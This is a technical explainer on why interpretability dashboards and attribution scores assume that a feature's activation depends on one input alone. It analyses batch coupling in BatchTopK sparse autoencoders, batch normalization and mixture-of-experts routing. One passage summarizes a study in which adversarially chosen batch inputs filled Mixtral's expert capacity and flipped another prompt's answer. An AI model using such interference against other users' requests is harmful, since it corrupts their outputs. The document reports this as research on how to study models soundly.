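# Why feature dashboards and attribution require activations to be a function of one input alone

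## What dashboards and attribution scores assume about a feature's value

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. They break the network's internal state into features, learned units that each ideally stand for one concept, and describe each feature by a few measurements: which texts it is most active on, how its activity is distributed over ordinary text, how the model's behaviour changes when someone turns it up, and how much it contributes to a given answer. All of these start from the feature's activation on an input, a number that researchers assume depends on that input alone. But software runs inputs through a network in groups, called batches, and in some systems the other inputs in the batch change the number.

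### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the main vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to. In this section, $h(x)$ is a vector at a chosen point in the model while it processes input $x$.

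Single entries of such vectors, the neurons, often make poor units of study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text alike. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple second network that rewrites $h(x)$ as a sum of a few active features. Its encoder first computes a number for each feature $i$, the pre-activation:

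$$a_i(x) = \big(W_e\,(h(x) - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. A rule then decides which features stay on. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. What comes out is the activation, $f_i(x)$, and from the activations the decoder rebuilds the original vector:

$$h(x) \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

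The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, which is added to the model's state when the feature is on. A penalty during training pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and the run they studied most closely has 4,096 features.

Other SAEs differ mainly in the activation rule. Barez and colleagues list JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps the k largest pre-activations of an input. With ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK, $h(x)$ alone determines which features are on. With BatchTopK, the other inputs in the batch also matter, because the rule keeps the largest activations across the whole batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) acknowledge this dependency in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that introduced the rule.

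### What a dashboard contains

Bricken and colleagues published an interface with a page for every feature. Such a page is now called a dashboard. It shows texts on which the feature is active, at several strengths, and a histogram of the activations. It also lists the tokens the feature makes more or less likely to come next, and marks which predictions get worse when the feature is ablated (set to zero).

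The numbers on these pages are evidence of what a feature represents. One feature in the 2023 paper appears to stand for Arabic script. Arabic text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises with the activation, from 25% where the feature is barely on to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. So the claim "this is an Arabic feature" is a claim about which inputs received which values. Bricken and colleagues also warn against reading only the top of the range, because many neurons that mix several concepts seem to represent just one there. For their human evaluation, they divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. An annotator scored 412 of these intervals across 162 features and neurons.

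Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin created, still uses this format. It covers more than thirty models and lets users search over 50 million features and other vectors. A typical page describes feature 6859 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Neuronpedia labels the feature as responding to terms related to "density", and the tokens it promotes most are "densities" and "density". The dashboard draws on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens in total, and lists an activation density of 0.216%. If that figure comes from the same prompts, the feature was active on about 10,000 tokens.

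The label also comes from the activations. Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features* explains that the platform shows a language model the feature's top activations and asks it what the feature is about. A wrong ranking of examples can therefore produce a wrong description. Visitors can also enter their own text and see how strongly the feature activates. Anyone who compares that activation with the examples on the page assumes that the two computations would give the same text the same value.

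They may not run under the same conditions. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source package from Decode Research that generates data for Neuronpedia, has a setting for the number of tokens in each forward pass (one run of the data through the model). Its example uses 256, which a user would normally change to suit their machine's memory. Larger projects use inference servers, programs built to answer many requests at once. *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified one and collected 3 billion internal vectors from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in a single night. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia's own activations, steering and circuit tracing now run on an engine that by default uses vLLM, a widely used inference server. Nearly every published activation was therefore computed as part of a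 batch. This doesn't make a dashboard wrong. The SAE behind the "density" feature uses JumpReLU, so the rule that switches its features on and off involves no other input.

### f(x) and f(x; B)

Interpretability papers write a feature's activation as $f_i(x)$, a function of the input $x$ alone. If the rest of the batch also affects the activation, it is $f_i(x; B)$, where $B$ includes the other inputs (the companions of $x$), how many there are, and how they and $x$ are arranged. The dependence can come from the SAE's rule or from the model, in which case the vector $h$ already varies with $B$ before it reaches the SAE. Both cases can be called batch coupling.

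A system is batch-invariant when $B$ makes no difference. To put it exactly, let $F_p(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the activation that the system returns for the input in slot $p$ of a batch of $n$. Batch invariance requires

$$F_p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f(x_p) \quad \text{for every } n, \text{ every } p \text{ and every choice of the other inputs.}$$

Dashboards and attribution scores require a feature's activation on an input to be the same whether the model processes that input alone or in a batch with 255 others. Replacing the other inputs or shuffling the batch must not change the activation.

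A system can meet only part of the requirement that an activation depend on one input alone. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He of the AI lab Thinking Machines, describes matrix multiplication routines whose result for one row changes with the number of rows in the batch, but not with the contents of the other rows. Most of these routines give a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, but one type, called stream-k, does not. Batch normalization rescales each value by the mean and variance of the batch, which depend on the other inputs' contents but not on their order. If shuffling a batch changes nothing, the activations may therefore still depend on the batch's size or on the contents of the other inputs.

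The notation has a precedent in *Batch Normalization* (2015), where Ioffe and Szegedy introduce the technique and write the normalized value as $\text{Norm}(x, \mathcal{X})$, with the whole set of examples as a second argument. They point out that the operation does not treat each training example independently. They accept this during training because it makes training faster, but for a finished network they write that "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically," so they replace the batch's statistics with fixed ones from the training data. They were concerned with a classifier's output, but the same principle applies to a feature's activation, which interpretability researchers also read as an output.

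### Coupled systems can be deterministic

Ioffe and Szegedy's sentence sets two conditions, and a system can satisfy "deterministically" while violating "only on the input". Run-to-run randomness means that the same program gives different results on the same data, for instance because parallel processors finish their additions in a different order each time. Batch coupling doesn't require randomness. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics processor 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit. They argue that a language model's whole forward pass is deterministic in this sense, so a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same outputs. An individual user still sees varying results because they control only their own request, and the other requests depend on the server's load.

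If a dashboard script reads its dataset in a fixed order, it forms the same batches on every run. A deterministic system will then reproduce every figure exactly, even if its activations depend on the other inputs in the batch. This agreement between runs shows that $f_i(x; B)$ is stable for that particular batch $B$, but it is not evidence that the value depends on $x$ alone.

Repeating the run does not help either. Random noise averages out over many runs, but an activation that depends on the other inputs in its batch stays the same until those inputs change. One could redraw the other inputs many times and report the average, $\mathbb{E}_B[f_i(x; B)]$. That average is a reasonable quantity, but it is a property of $x$ only relative to a chosen corpus and batch size. A dashboard that takes each value from one pass over its dataset contains a single draw for each input.

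### What counts as one input

For an image classifier, the input $x$ is an image. For a language model that generates text, $x$ is a token together with all the text before it in the same prompt. The token's vector legitimately depends on that earlier text through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, but it doesn't depend on anything later in the prompt.

Features often capture dependence on the earlier text. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for DNA sequences that may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence but is the only active feature by the end of a long one. In one of their larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives features their own timescales across the tokens of a text. A value that carries over from earlier tokens is still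 a function of $x$, because $x$ includes those tokens. Cutting a long document down to 128 tokens can therefore change a feature's value without any batch coupling, because a token that loses part of its preceding text is a different input.

Later tokens of the same prompt are outside $x$, just as other prompts are, but they are easier to miss. An SAE usually receives a batch of token vectors, and a batch of 256 might hold two complete prompts of 128 tokens each. The fifth token of a prompt then shares its batch with the 123 tokens that follow it. If the SAE's rule makes each token's activations depend on the rest of the batch, the end of a text can switch off a feature at its beginning. That value could not be computed while the model was writing the text, because the later tokens did not yet exist at the fifth token.

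How the software splits up a single input should not matter either. Thinking Machines gives the example of the 1,000th token in a sequence. The server may process it together with the 999 tokens before it, or by itself, using stored results for those 999. A batch-invariant system has to return the same numbers both ways, because the input is the same.

### Where the value enters each result

Let $D$ be the collection of inputs behind a dashboard. The list of top examples for feature $i$ is

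$$T_i = \text{the } m \text{ inputs } x \in D \text{ with the largest } f_i(x).$$

A feature dashboard ranks inputs by their activations. The ranking combines inputs from thousands of different batches, so it makes sense only if a 7.2 from one batch and a 7.1 from another are on the same scale.

A histogram counts the inputs whose activation falls into each bin $b$:

$$H_i(b) = \big|\{x \in D : f_i(x) \in b\}\big|$$

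Activation density is the special case in which we count the inputs with $f_i(x) > 0$ and divide by the size of $D$. When the bins run from zero to the feature's maximum, as the 11 intervals in Bricken and colleagues do, the largest activation sets the bin edges, so changing that one value can change the whole histogram.

Steering changes the model's behaviour by editing $h(x)$ along the feature's direction. To hold a feature at a chosen value $c$, the experimenter replaces $h(x)$ with

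$$h'(x) = h(x) + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i, \qquad c = \alpha \max_{x' \in D} f_i(x').$$

Bricken and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ for the Arabic feature. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the feature at its maximum observed value, and sampled the continuation. Ablation is the case $c = 0$. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended feature steering to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. The formula uses the activation twice, subtracting its current value and using its maximum as the unit of strength. Some tools instead add a multiple of $d_i$, which doesn't require the current value but still relies on that unit if the experimenter chose the multiple by looking at a dashboard.

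An attribution score for the effect of feature $i$ on an output $o$ has, in its most common form, the activation as a factor:

$$A_{i \to o}(x) = f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot g_o(x)\big)$$

$g_o(x)$ is the rate at which the output changes with $h(x)$. In the one-layer model of 2023, this rate is nearly the same for all inputs, and the term in brackets is roughly the token weight that the dashboard displays. For deeper models, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) assembles such effects into an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the answer on a particular prompt. Its features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, computes the direct effect of every non-zero feature on every other feature and on the output. A feature's activation thus scales its effects and determines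 whether it appears in the graph, since a feature at zero gets no node.

A researcher tracing a single prompt can run it alone, with $B$ empty, so that no other inputs affect the graph. But to read the graph, the researcher looks up each node on its dashboard, where the labels and examples came from full batches. In a coupled system, the graph shows $f_i(x; \varnothing)$ while the dashboard shows $f_i(x'; B)$, and the inputs that turn the feature on can differ between the two settings.

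## How a sparse autoencoder can tie one input's features to the rest of the batch

Batch coupling can arise entirely inside the SAE. BatchTopK can turn a feature on for an input $x$ in one batch and off in another, even if the model computes the same vector $h(x)$ and the encoder computes the same pre-activations in both. BatchTopK is a modification of TopK, which doesn't have this problem.

### From TopK to BatchTopK

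TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations of each input, and Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150. This lets the developer choose the number of active features directly, whereas older methods require tuning a penalty until the number comes out right. But every input gets the same number. The marker that opens a text carries almost no information, yet it gets as many features as any word in the middle of a complicated sentence.

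BatchTopK keeps the average at k and lets individual inputs differ. For a batch of $n$ inputs and an SAE with $m$ features, it works as follows:

1. Compute the pre-activations of all the inputs, which gives a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns.
2. Flatten the table into one list of $n \times m$ numbers.
3. Find the $n \times k$ largest numbers in the list.
4. Set all the others to zero.
5. Reshape the list into $n$ rows, one for each input.

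*Training SAEs* (Stevens, 2025) gives short PyTorch implementations of TopK and BatchTopK. The main difference is that TopK searches each row separately, while BatchTopK first flattens the table into a single list, which doesn't record which input each number came from. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained on batches of 4,096 tokens. With 12,288 features and k = 32, the list has about 50 million entries, and BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of them.

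Let $c(B)$ be the cutoff, the smallest number that survives in batch $B$. Ties aside, the activation is

$$f_i(x; B) = \begin{cases} a_i(x) & \text{if } a_i(x) \ge c(B) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The pre-activation $a_i(x)$ depends on $x$ alone. The companions enter only through the cutoff.

In BatchTopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with the fewest active features were start-of-text markers. With the same average number of active features, BatchTopK reconstructed the vectors of both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did.

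BatchTopK has since become one of the standard choices. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) treats it and JumpReLU as the two state-of-the-art rules. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, recommends the same two and labels TopK a legacy architecture. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most practitioners avoid JumpReLU because BatchTopK is much easier to train.

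Several papers from 2026 use BatchTopK. Levinson (2026) chose it for *MetaSAEs* after comparing it with JumpReLU in eight configurations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses it throughout, with k = 20, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses it as the baseline. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares BatchTopK SAEs with those of Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. The big public collections mostly use other rules, though. Barez and colleagues list JumpReLU and TopK as the most commonly reported variants for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and both generations of Gemma Scope use JumpReLU.

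Most of these BatchTopK SAEs should not tie an input's features to the rest of its batch once training is over. SAELens, for example, saves them with a fixed threshold in place of the batch-dependent cutoff. This dependence gets into published results when someone computes activations with the training rule. That mistake is easy to make. In Stevens's code, for instance, a single training-mode flag determines which rule applies.

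### One input in four batches

A small example with k = 2 and four features shows how the rest of the batch can affect one input's features. Input A has pre-activations of 5.0, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.3. Input B's are lower, at 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and input C's are higher, at 6.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.5.

| Batch | Numbers kept (n × k) | Cutoff | Activations of A | A's active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
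| A alone | 2 | 2.2 | 5.0, 2.2, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 1.0 | 5.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| A and C | 4 | 3.0 | 5.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 2.2 | 5.0, 2.2, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 |

In a batch by itself, A gets the same result as it would under TopK, as any input does. When A is batched with B, it gains a feature, because only one of B's numbers is among the four largest. When A is batched with C, it has one fewer active feature than it does alone. When all three are batched together, A has the same active features as it does alone, but B has none, so the SAE reconstructs B's vector from the decoder's offset alone.

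BatchTopK never rescales the activations it keeps. Feature 1 is at 5.0 in all four batches, and feature 2 is either at 2.2 or at zero. The rest of the batch therefore affects only whether a feature is on. This dependence is hard to notice because, for a given input, a feature has exactly the same value in every batch where it is on. The changes are also never small, because a feature that switches off loses its whole activation, which was at least as large as the old cutoff.

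Some measurements depend only on whether each feature is active. To count how often pairs of features are active on the same token, Levinson calibrated a threshold for each feature on 5 million tokens, so that the on/off decisions would be reproducible and independent of the batch's composition.

What a companion does to A depends on how many of its numbers exceed A's, and it makes no difference by how much. If C's largest value were 60 instead of 6, A's activations would stay the same. In general, a feature with a positive pre-activation stays on as long as fewer than $n \times k$ other numbers in the batch are larger. (If the whole batch has no more than $n \times k$ positive numbers, they all survive and the companions have no influence.)

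Overall scale matters because BatchTopK compares pre-activations across inputs. Halving all four of C's pre-activations, to 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.25, turns A's feature 2 back on. Under TopK, the halving would not change which features are on for any input. With BatchTopK, a token with a long vector will therefore tend to have more features on, leaving fewer for the other tokens in the batch, even if its features are no more informative than theirs. Stevens recommends scaling the data to a standard average length, but individual tokens still vary around that average.

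Features just above the cutoff are most at risk of switching off when the rest of the batch changes. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared texts with their paraphrases to see which features stayed active in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. Features closest to the cutoff switched off 94.1% of the time, while those farthest above it did so only 0.6% of the time. Rare features often lay close to the cutoff. Paraphrasing changes the input itself, whereas changing the other inputs in the batch only moves the cutoff, so the experiment doesn't test batch coupling. But a feature close to the cutoff can easily switch off in either case, so changes to the rest of the batch would probably also have more effect on rare, specific features, which are often the ones researchers most want to study.

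Some software also makes an input's features depend on batch size. Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE* documents a library in which the user sets the number of activations to keep for the entire batch, and the software doesn't multiply it by $n$. A setting of 50 allows 50 active features for an input on its own but an average of five per input in a batch of ten. Adding identical copies of A to the batch therefore switches features off, whereas under the original rule each of ten copies keeps the same two features as A alone. This library also replaces the rule with a stored threshold when the user puts the SAE into evaluation mode.

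### How much the cutoff moves

BatchTopK would be harmless if the cutoff were the same in every batch, and it is nearly the same across large, well-mixed batches. Let $N_x(t)$ be the number of features whose pre-activation on input $x$ exceeds $t$, and let $t^*$ be the level at which $N_x(t^*)$ averages k over the corpus. As a well-mixed batch grows, its average of $N_x(t)$ approaches the corpus average, so the cutoff approaches $t^*$.

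For a batch of $n$ independently drawn inputs, the usual formula for a sample quantile gives the size of the fluctuations:

$$\text{standard deviation of } c(B) \approx \frac{\sigma}{g\,\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $N_x(t^*)$ across inputs, and $g$ is the density of pre-activations around the cutoff (the average number per input per unit of activation). The fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving them takes a batch four times as large. They also grow with $\sigma$, the variation in how many features different inputs need, which BatchTopK is meant to accommodate.

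The number of features that change state is easier to calculate. If the cutoff stayed at $t^*$, the number of active features would vary from batch to batch. BatchTopK makes up the difference from $n \times k$ by turning features on or off. Per input, this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the value of $g$. Suppose that $k$ is 32 and $\sigma$ is 16, a guess that is plausible given the range from one to more than 80. BatchTopK would then typically switch about a quarter of a feature per token in a training batch of 4,096 tokens, two per token in a batch of 64, and four per token in a batch of 16, which is an eighth of all active features.

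These figures assume that the tokens are independent. The original 2024 proposal for BatchTopK warned that this assumption fails at inference, because training batches mix tokens from many sequences, while the tokens a researcher later runs together are correlated in many ways. Even a weak correlation has a large effect. If the feature counts of any two tokens in the same text have a correlation of 0.1, the typical difference is 5.2 features per token for 128 tokens from a single text, compared with 1.4 for 128 tokens from unrelated texts. For a batch of 256 tokens, with 128 from each of two texts, it is 3.7.

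Longer texts barely help, because the 5.2 levels off at about 5.1 as the text grows. The cutoff in a batch on one topic also stabilizes as the batch grows, but at a value that suits the topic and differs from $t^*$. This is because BatchTopK can reallocate active features only among inputs in the same batch. For example, a file of dense program code might have 45 active features per token at $t^*$. If it fills a batch by itself, each token keeps only 32 on average, and the rest are set to zero. A page of simple, repetitive text that fills a batch also gets 32 per token on average, including weak features that would be off in a mixed batch.

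### Later tokens in the same prompt

The coupling remains even when a prompt is run by itself, because the SAE treats a prompt of $T$ tokens as a batch of $T$ rows and BatchTopK keeps the $T \times k$ largest values across those rows. Let A and C from the table be the first and second tokens of a prompt. Features 1 and 2 are both active on A when the prompt ends there, but adding C turns feature 2 off at A, even though the model's vector for A and all of A's pre-activations stay the same.

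Developers of language models have met the same difficulty. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) describes a model that saves computation by sending only the k tokens in a sequence with the largest routing scores through certain blocks. The paper calls this choice non-causal because whether a token is in the top k depends on the scores of later tokens, which aren't available while the model is generating text. The researchers tried two workarounds. One trains the routing scores so that a token's own score shows whether it would be chosen, and the other adds a small network to predict the choice.

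They had to solve the problem because their model could not otherwise generate text. SAE researchers can overlook it, because they usually apply the SAE to a finished text, where all the later tokens are available and BatchTopK runs without an error. The problem appears only if they also record activations while the model is writing. The software then typically processes one new token at a time, so $n = 1$ and every token gets exactly $k$ features. The tokens of the user's prompt are processed together and share a total of $nk$ features, so some can get more than others. An apparent difference between how the model reads and how it writes could therefore be only a difference in batch size.

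Prompt length also matters because the other tokens share the places that the marker at the start of a text leaves unused. Suppose that the marker uses a single feature and that k is 32. A batch made up of the marker and four other tokens has 160 places for active features, so the four tokens share 159, an average of almost 40 each. In a prompt of 128 tokens including the marker, the others average 32.2 each. So the short test prompts that researchers often write by hand will show more active features per word than the long passages behind a dashboard, even if the words have similar pre-activations.

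In some architectures, a change at one token also spreads forward. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives every feature a running state, which at each token keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its previous value and adds $1 - \lambda$ times the new activation. The SAE trains on continuous sequences of 256 tokens with BatchTopK. If BatchTopK switches off a feature at token 50 because of token 200, the feature's state is lower from token 50 onwards. For $\lambda = 0.99$, half of that reduction remains 69 tokens later.

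### The activation lottery

BatchTopK selects features solely by the size of their activations, which is a crude measure of importance. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that this creates an "activation lottery", in which rarely active features with extreme values crowd out features that are active more often, at moderate strength, and may be more informative. If an input has many of these moderate features, how many it keeps depends on whether its batch happens to contain extreme activations.

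The counting rule limits crowding out in a large batch, because each activation takes only one place, however large it is. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens can take at most about 41 of the 131,072 places in a batch of 4,096 tokens, so crowding out on a large scale requires a great many rare features. In a small batch on one topic, a few features can take most of the places. For example, if k is 2 and two features for legal language are strong on all ten tokens of a contract clause, they fill all 20 places and leave none for other features.

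As a remedy, Oozeer and colleagues propose Sampled-SAE, which adds a step before BatchTopK. This step scores each feature over the whole batch, for example by the combined size of its pre-activations across all tokens, and keeps only the $k \times \ell$ features with the highest scores. BatchTopK then selects activations from those features alone. With $\ell = 1$, only $k$ features are available to the whole batch, and the largest possible $\ell$ gives ordinary BatchTopK.

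They trained both kinds on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small research model, using 25 million tokens. With two of the scoring methods, features active on more than 10% of tokens were two to three times as common as with BatchTopK. Small pools also did better when the researchers used a handful of features to detect a given concept. BatchTopK did better on other measures. It left 2.5% of the variance in the model's vectors unexplained, against 4.7% for a Sampled-SAE that did well at detecting concepts. Its features were more similar across training runs with different random starting points, and automatic descriptions of them scored highest.

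These results show that the selection rule affects which features an SAE learns. They are weaker evidence for the lottery, because Oozeer and colleagues did not count how often a spike in one input switches off a feature in another. An experiment on artificial data with known features, some rare and strong, others frequent and weak, would have tested the idea more directly, but Sampled-SAE did not train reliably on that data.

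Sampled-SAE also makes an input's features depend more strongly on the other inputs in the batch. BatchTopK always keeps the feature with the largest pre-activation in the batch, but Sampled-SAE can turn it off if that feature has low activations on all the other inputs and so is left out of the pool.

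## How the underlying model can do the same: batch normalization, expert capacity and rounding

Replacing BatchTopK with another rule does not guarantee batch-invariant features, because the vector $h(x)$ may already depend on the batch when it reaches the SAE. Batch normalization layers create this dependence by design. Mixture-of-experts models create it when their experts reach capacity, and rounding during addition creates a small amount of it in nearly every model. The effect ranges from a change in the last digit to more than a standard deviation.

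### Batch normalization

Batch normalization keeps the values inside a network on a steady scale during training. Take one unit of the network, and let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be its values on the $n$ inputs of a batch. The layer computes their mean and variance,

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (u_j - \mu_B)^2,$$

and then rescales each value:

$$y_p = \gamma\,\frac{u_p - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

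The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the layer's training mode. In evaluation mode, it uses a fixed mean and variance estimated from many training batches, usually as running averages. As Ioffe and Szegedy point out, the layer then applies the same linear function to every value, so the rest of the batch doesn't affect the result.

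Suppose that the unit's value on input $x$ is 4 and that the batch contains two companions. With $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, the layer gives:

| Values on the two companions | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Normalized value for $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 1.63 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.22 |
| 2 and 12 | 6 | 4.32 | −0.46 |

Only one companion differs between the rows. If a ReLU follows the layer, the unit is on in the middle row and off in the other two. In evaluation mode, with a stored mean of 3 and a stored standard deviation of 2, the result would be 0.5 in all three. BatchTopK either keeps an activation unchanged or sets it to zero, whereas batch normalization changes the value itself by an amount that depends on the size of the companion's value. Reordering the examples within a batch does not affect the result.

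Batch normalization breaks down in very small batches. The normalized values in a batch of $n$ inputs sum to zero and their squares sum to $n$, so none of them can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$. In a batch of two, one input gets +1 and the other gets −1, however much or little they differ. In a batch of one, the formula gives zero for every input.

In larger batches of $n$ independently drawn inputs, the batch mean varies by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which is 0.18 for 32 inputs and 0.06 for 256. As with BatchTopK, a large batch helps only if it is well mixed. If a researcher runs 256 photographs of snow together, a unit that detects white surfaces will average zero over them, because the layer subtracts the unit's mean over those same photographs.

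This mostly concerns image models, because large language models generally use other methods, such as RMSNorm, which rescales each token's vector by the size of that vector's own entries. The danger with image models is forgetting to switch to evaluation mode. A new PyTorch model starts in training mode, and a batch of ordinary size runs in either mode without an error. A run in training mode also updates the stored running averages, so computing a dashboard in the wrong mode slightly changes the results of later runs in evaluation mode.

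### Experts with limited room

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with a set of parallel networks, the experts. For each token vector $z$, a small router scores the experts and selects the $k$ with the highest scores, the set $S(z)$. The layer then adds their weighted outputs to the token's vector:

$$z' = z + \sum_{i \in S(z)} g_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

Here $e_i(z)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(z)$ is its weight. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, sends each token to two of them, so it uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token.

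Up to this point the routing depends on the token alone. The batch comes in when developers limit how many tokens an expert may process at once, because the busiest expert holds up all the others. For a batch of $N$ tokens and $E$ experts, the usual limit is

$$\text{capacity} = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{C\,k\,N}{E}\right)$$

where $C$ is a factor that the developer chooses. With $C = 1$, each expert has room for exactly the average load. When an expert is full, the software typically drops any further tokens, which means that the expert's term disappears from the sum and the token continues without it.

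In the common version of this scheme, the order of the batch affects which tokens each expert processes. The software goes through the batch from the first token to the last and assigns each to its first-choice expert, then goes through again for the second choices. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and it is the first choice for all four tokens in a batch of two two-token inputs. The input that comes first in the batch gets both places and the other gets none. Swapping the inputs reverses the result.

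A dropped token loses a whole expert's contribution, and the remaining experts don't make up for it. In *BASE*, Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri (2026) compared the outputs of experts that process the same token in three models. The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was about 0.04, so the outputs point in almost unrelated directions. Any feature whose encoder reads the missing direction can change substantially. Later layers work from the altered vector, and attention passes the change to later tokens in the same text.

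*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated this influence in a toy experiment. The researchers gave Mixtral an artificial capacity limit and a batch of eight 12-token inputs, one of which was the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". The model's most likely next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%, followed by "1" at about 20%. But when the researchers chose the other inputs to interfere, one expert filled up before the software reached the prompt's token, and "1" became the most likely answer.

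The limit in this test was 38 of the batch's 96 tokens, or about 0.4 of the batch. When Hayes and colleagues varied the limit, the prediction flipped at 0.2 and 0.4 but not at 0.5 or above. Each expert in Mixtral receives a quarter of the tokens on average, so a limit of 0.5 is twice the average load. At 0.2, some tokens must be dropped even if the load is spread equally. Placing the prompt first in the batch also prevented the flip. Default Mixtral has no capacity limit and was unaffected.

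The experiment shows that one input in a batch can change another's output by filling experts to capacity. It provides little evidence about how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose the other inputs to cause it and the two answers were already close. Measurements of ordinary text suggest that overflow itself would be common. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the busiest expert in OLMoE, another open model, can receive more than seven times the average load.

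He and colleagues also tested different rules for choosing which tokens to drop. With a capacity of 1.5 times the average load, dropping the latest arrivals reduced the average score on eight benchmarks from 64.0 to 55.1, while dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores reduced it only to 63.1. They call the score-based rule stable because shuffling the batch doesn't change which tokens it drops. But the rule still depends on the contents of the other inputs in the batch, since a token keeps its place only if enough of the other tokens have lower scores.

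### Routing in the models of 2025 and 2026

Most current models avoid dropping tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, drops none in training or inference, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The developers of Mellum2 also chose routing without a capacity limit, although this initially made each training step take about 15% longer, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the same default in NVIDIA's training library, with a capacity limit as an option. He and colleagues note that existing models often run without dropping tokens at inference, so they had to add the limit themselves.

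Some systems for unusual hardware are exceptions. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) presents one for processors that need fixed-size inputs, so each expert has a fixed capacity. The system drops roughly 10–20% of tokens and loses only about 1% in accuracy. That small loss is not very reassuring for interpretability, because a token's vectors change when it loses an expert, and an SAE takes these vectors as input, even if the model can still answer correctly.

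To run faster, some newer methods go further and choose experts for the batch as a whole. When a model writes text for many users at once, much of the time goes into fetching experts from memory. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, so a batch of 16 tokens would need about 82 different experts in each layer if routing were uniform. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) guarantees each token only its few highest-ranked experts, then fills the token's remaining places with experts that other tokens in the batch already require. This made the expert layers 39% faster in Qwen3-30B and 15% faster in the larger Qwen3-235B, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

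With this method, an input run by itself can use only its guaranteed experts, because there are no other inputs in the batch whose experts it could share. Oncescu and colleagues tested the guaranteed experts alone. With three per token, Qwen3-235B scored 17.5% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 81.4% when tokens could also use the experts of other inputs in the batch. So a researcher who traces a single prompt on a server using this method, to avoid batch effects, would be studying a much weaker model than the one users get.

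In *BASE*, Abbasi and colleagues estimate how much the layer's output would change across the whole batch without each expert, and load only a fixed number of the most important ones. An expert that matters greatly to one token can be left out in favor of experts that matter moderately to many, and no token is guaranteed any experts. At a generous setting, this made Qwen3-30B 60% faster than normal and kept its average accuracy within 0.4 points.

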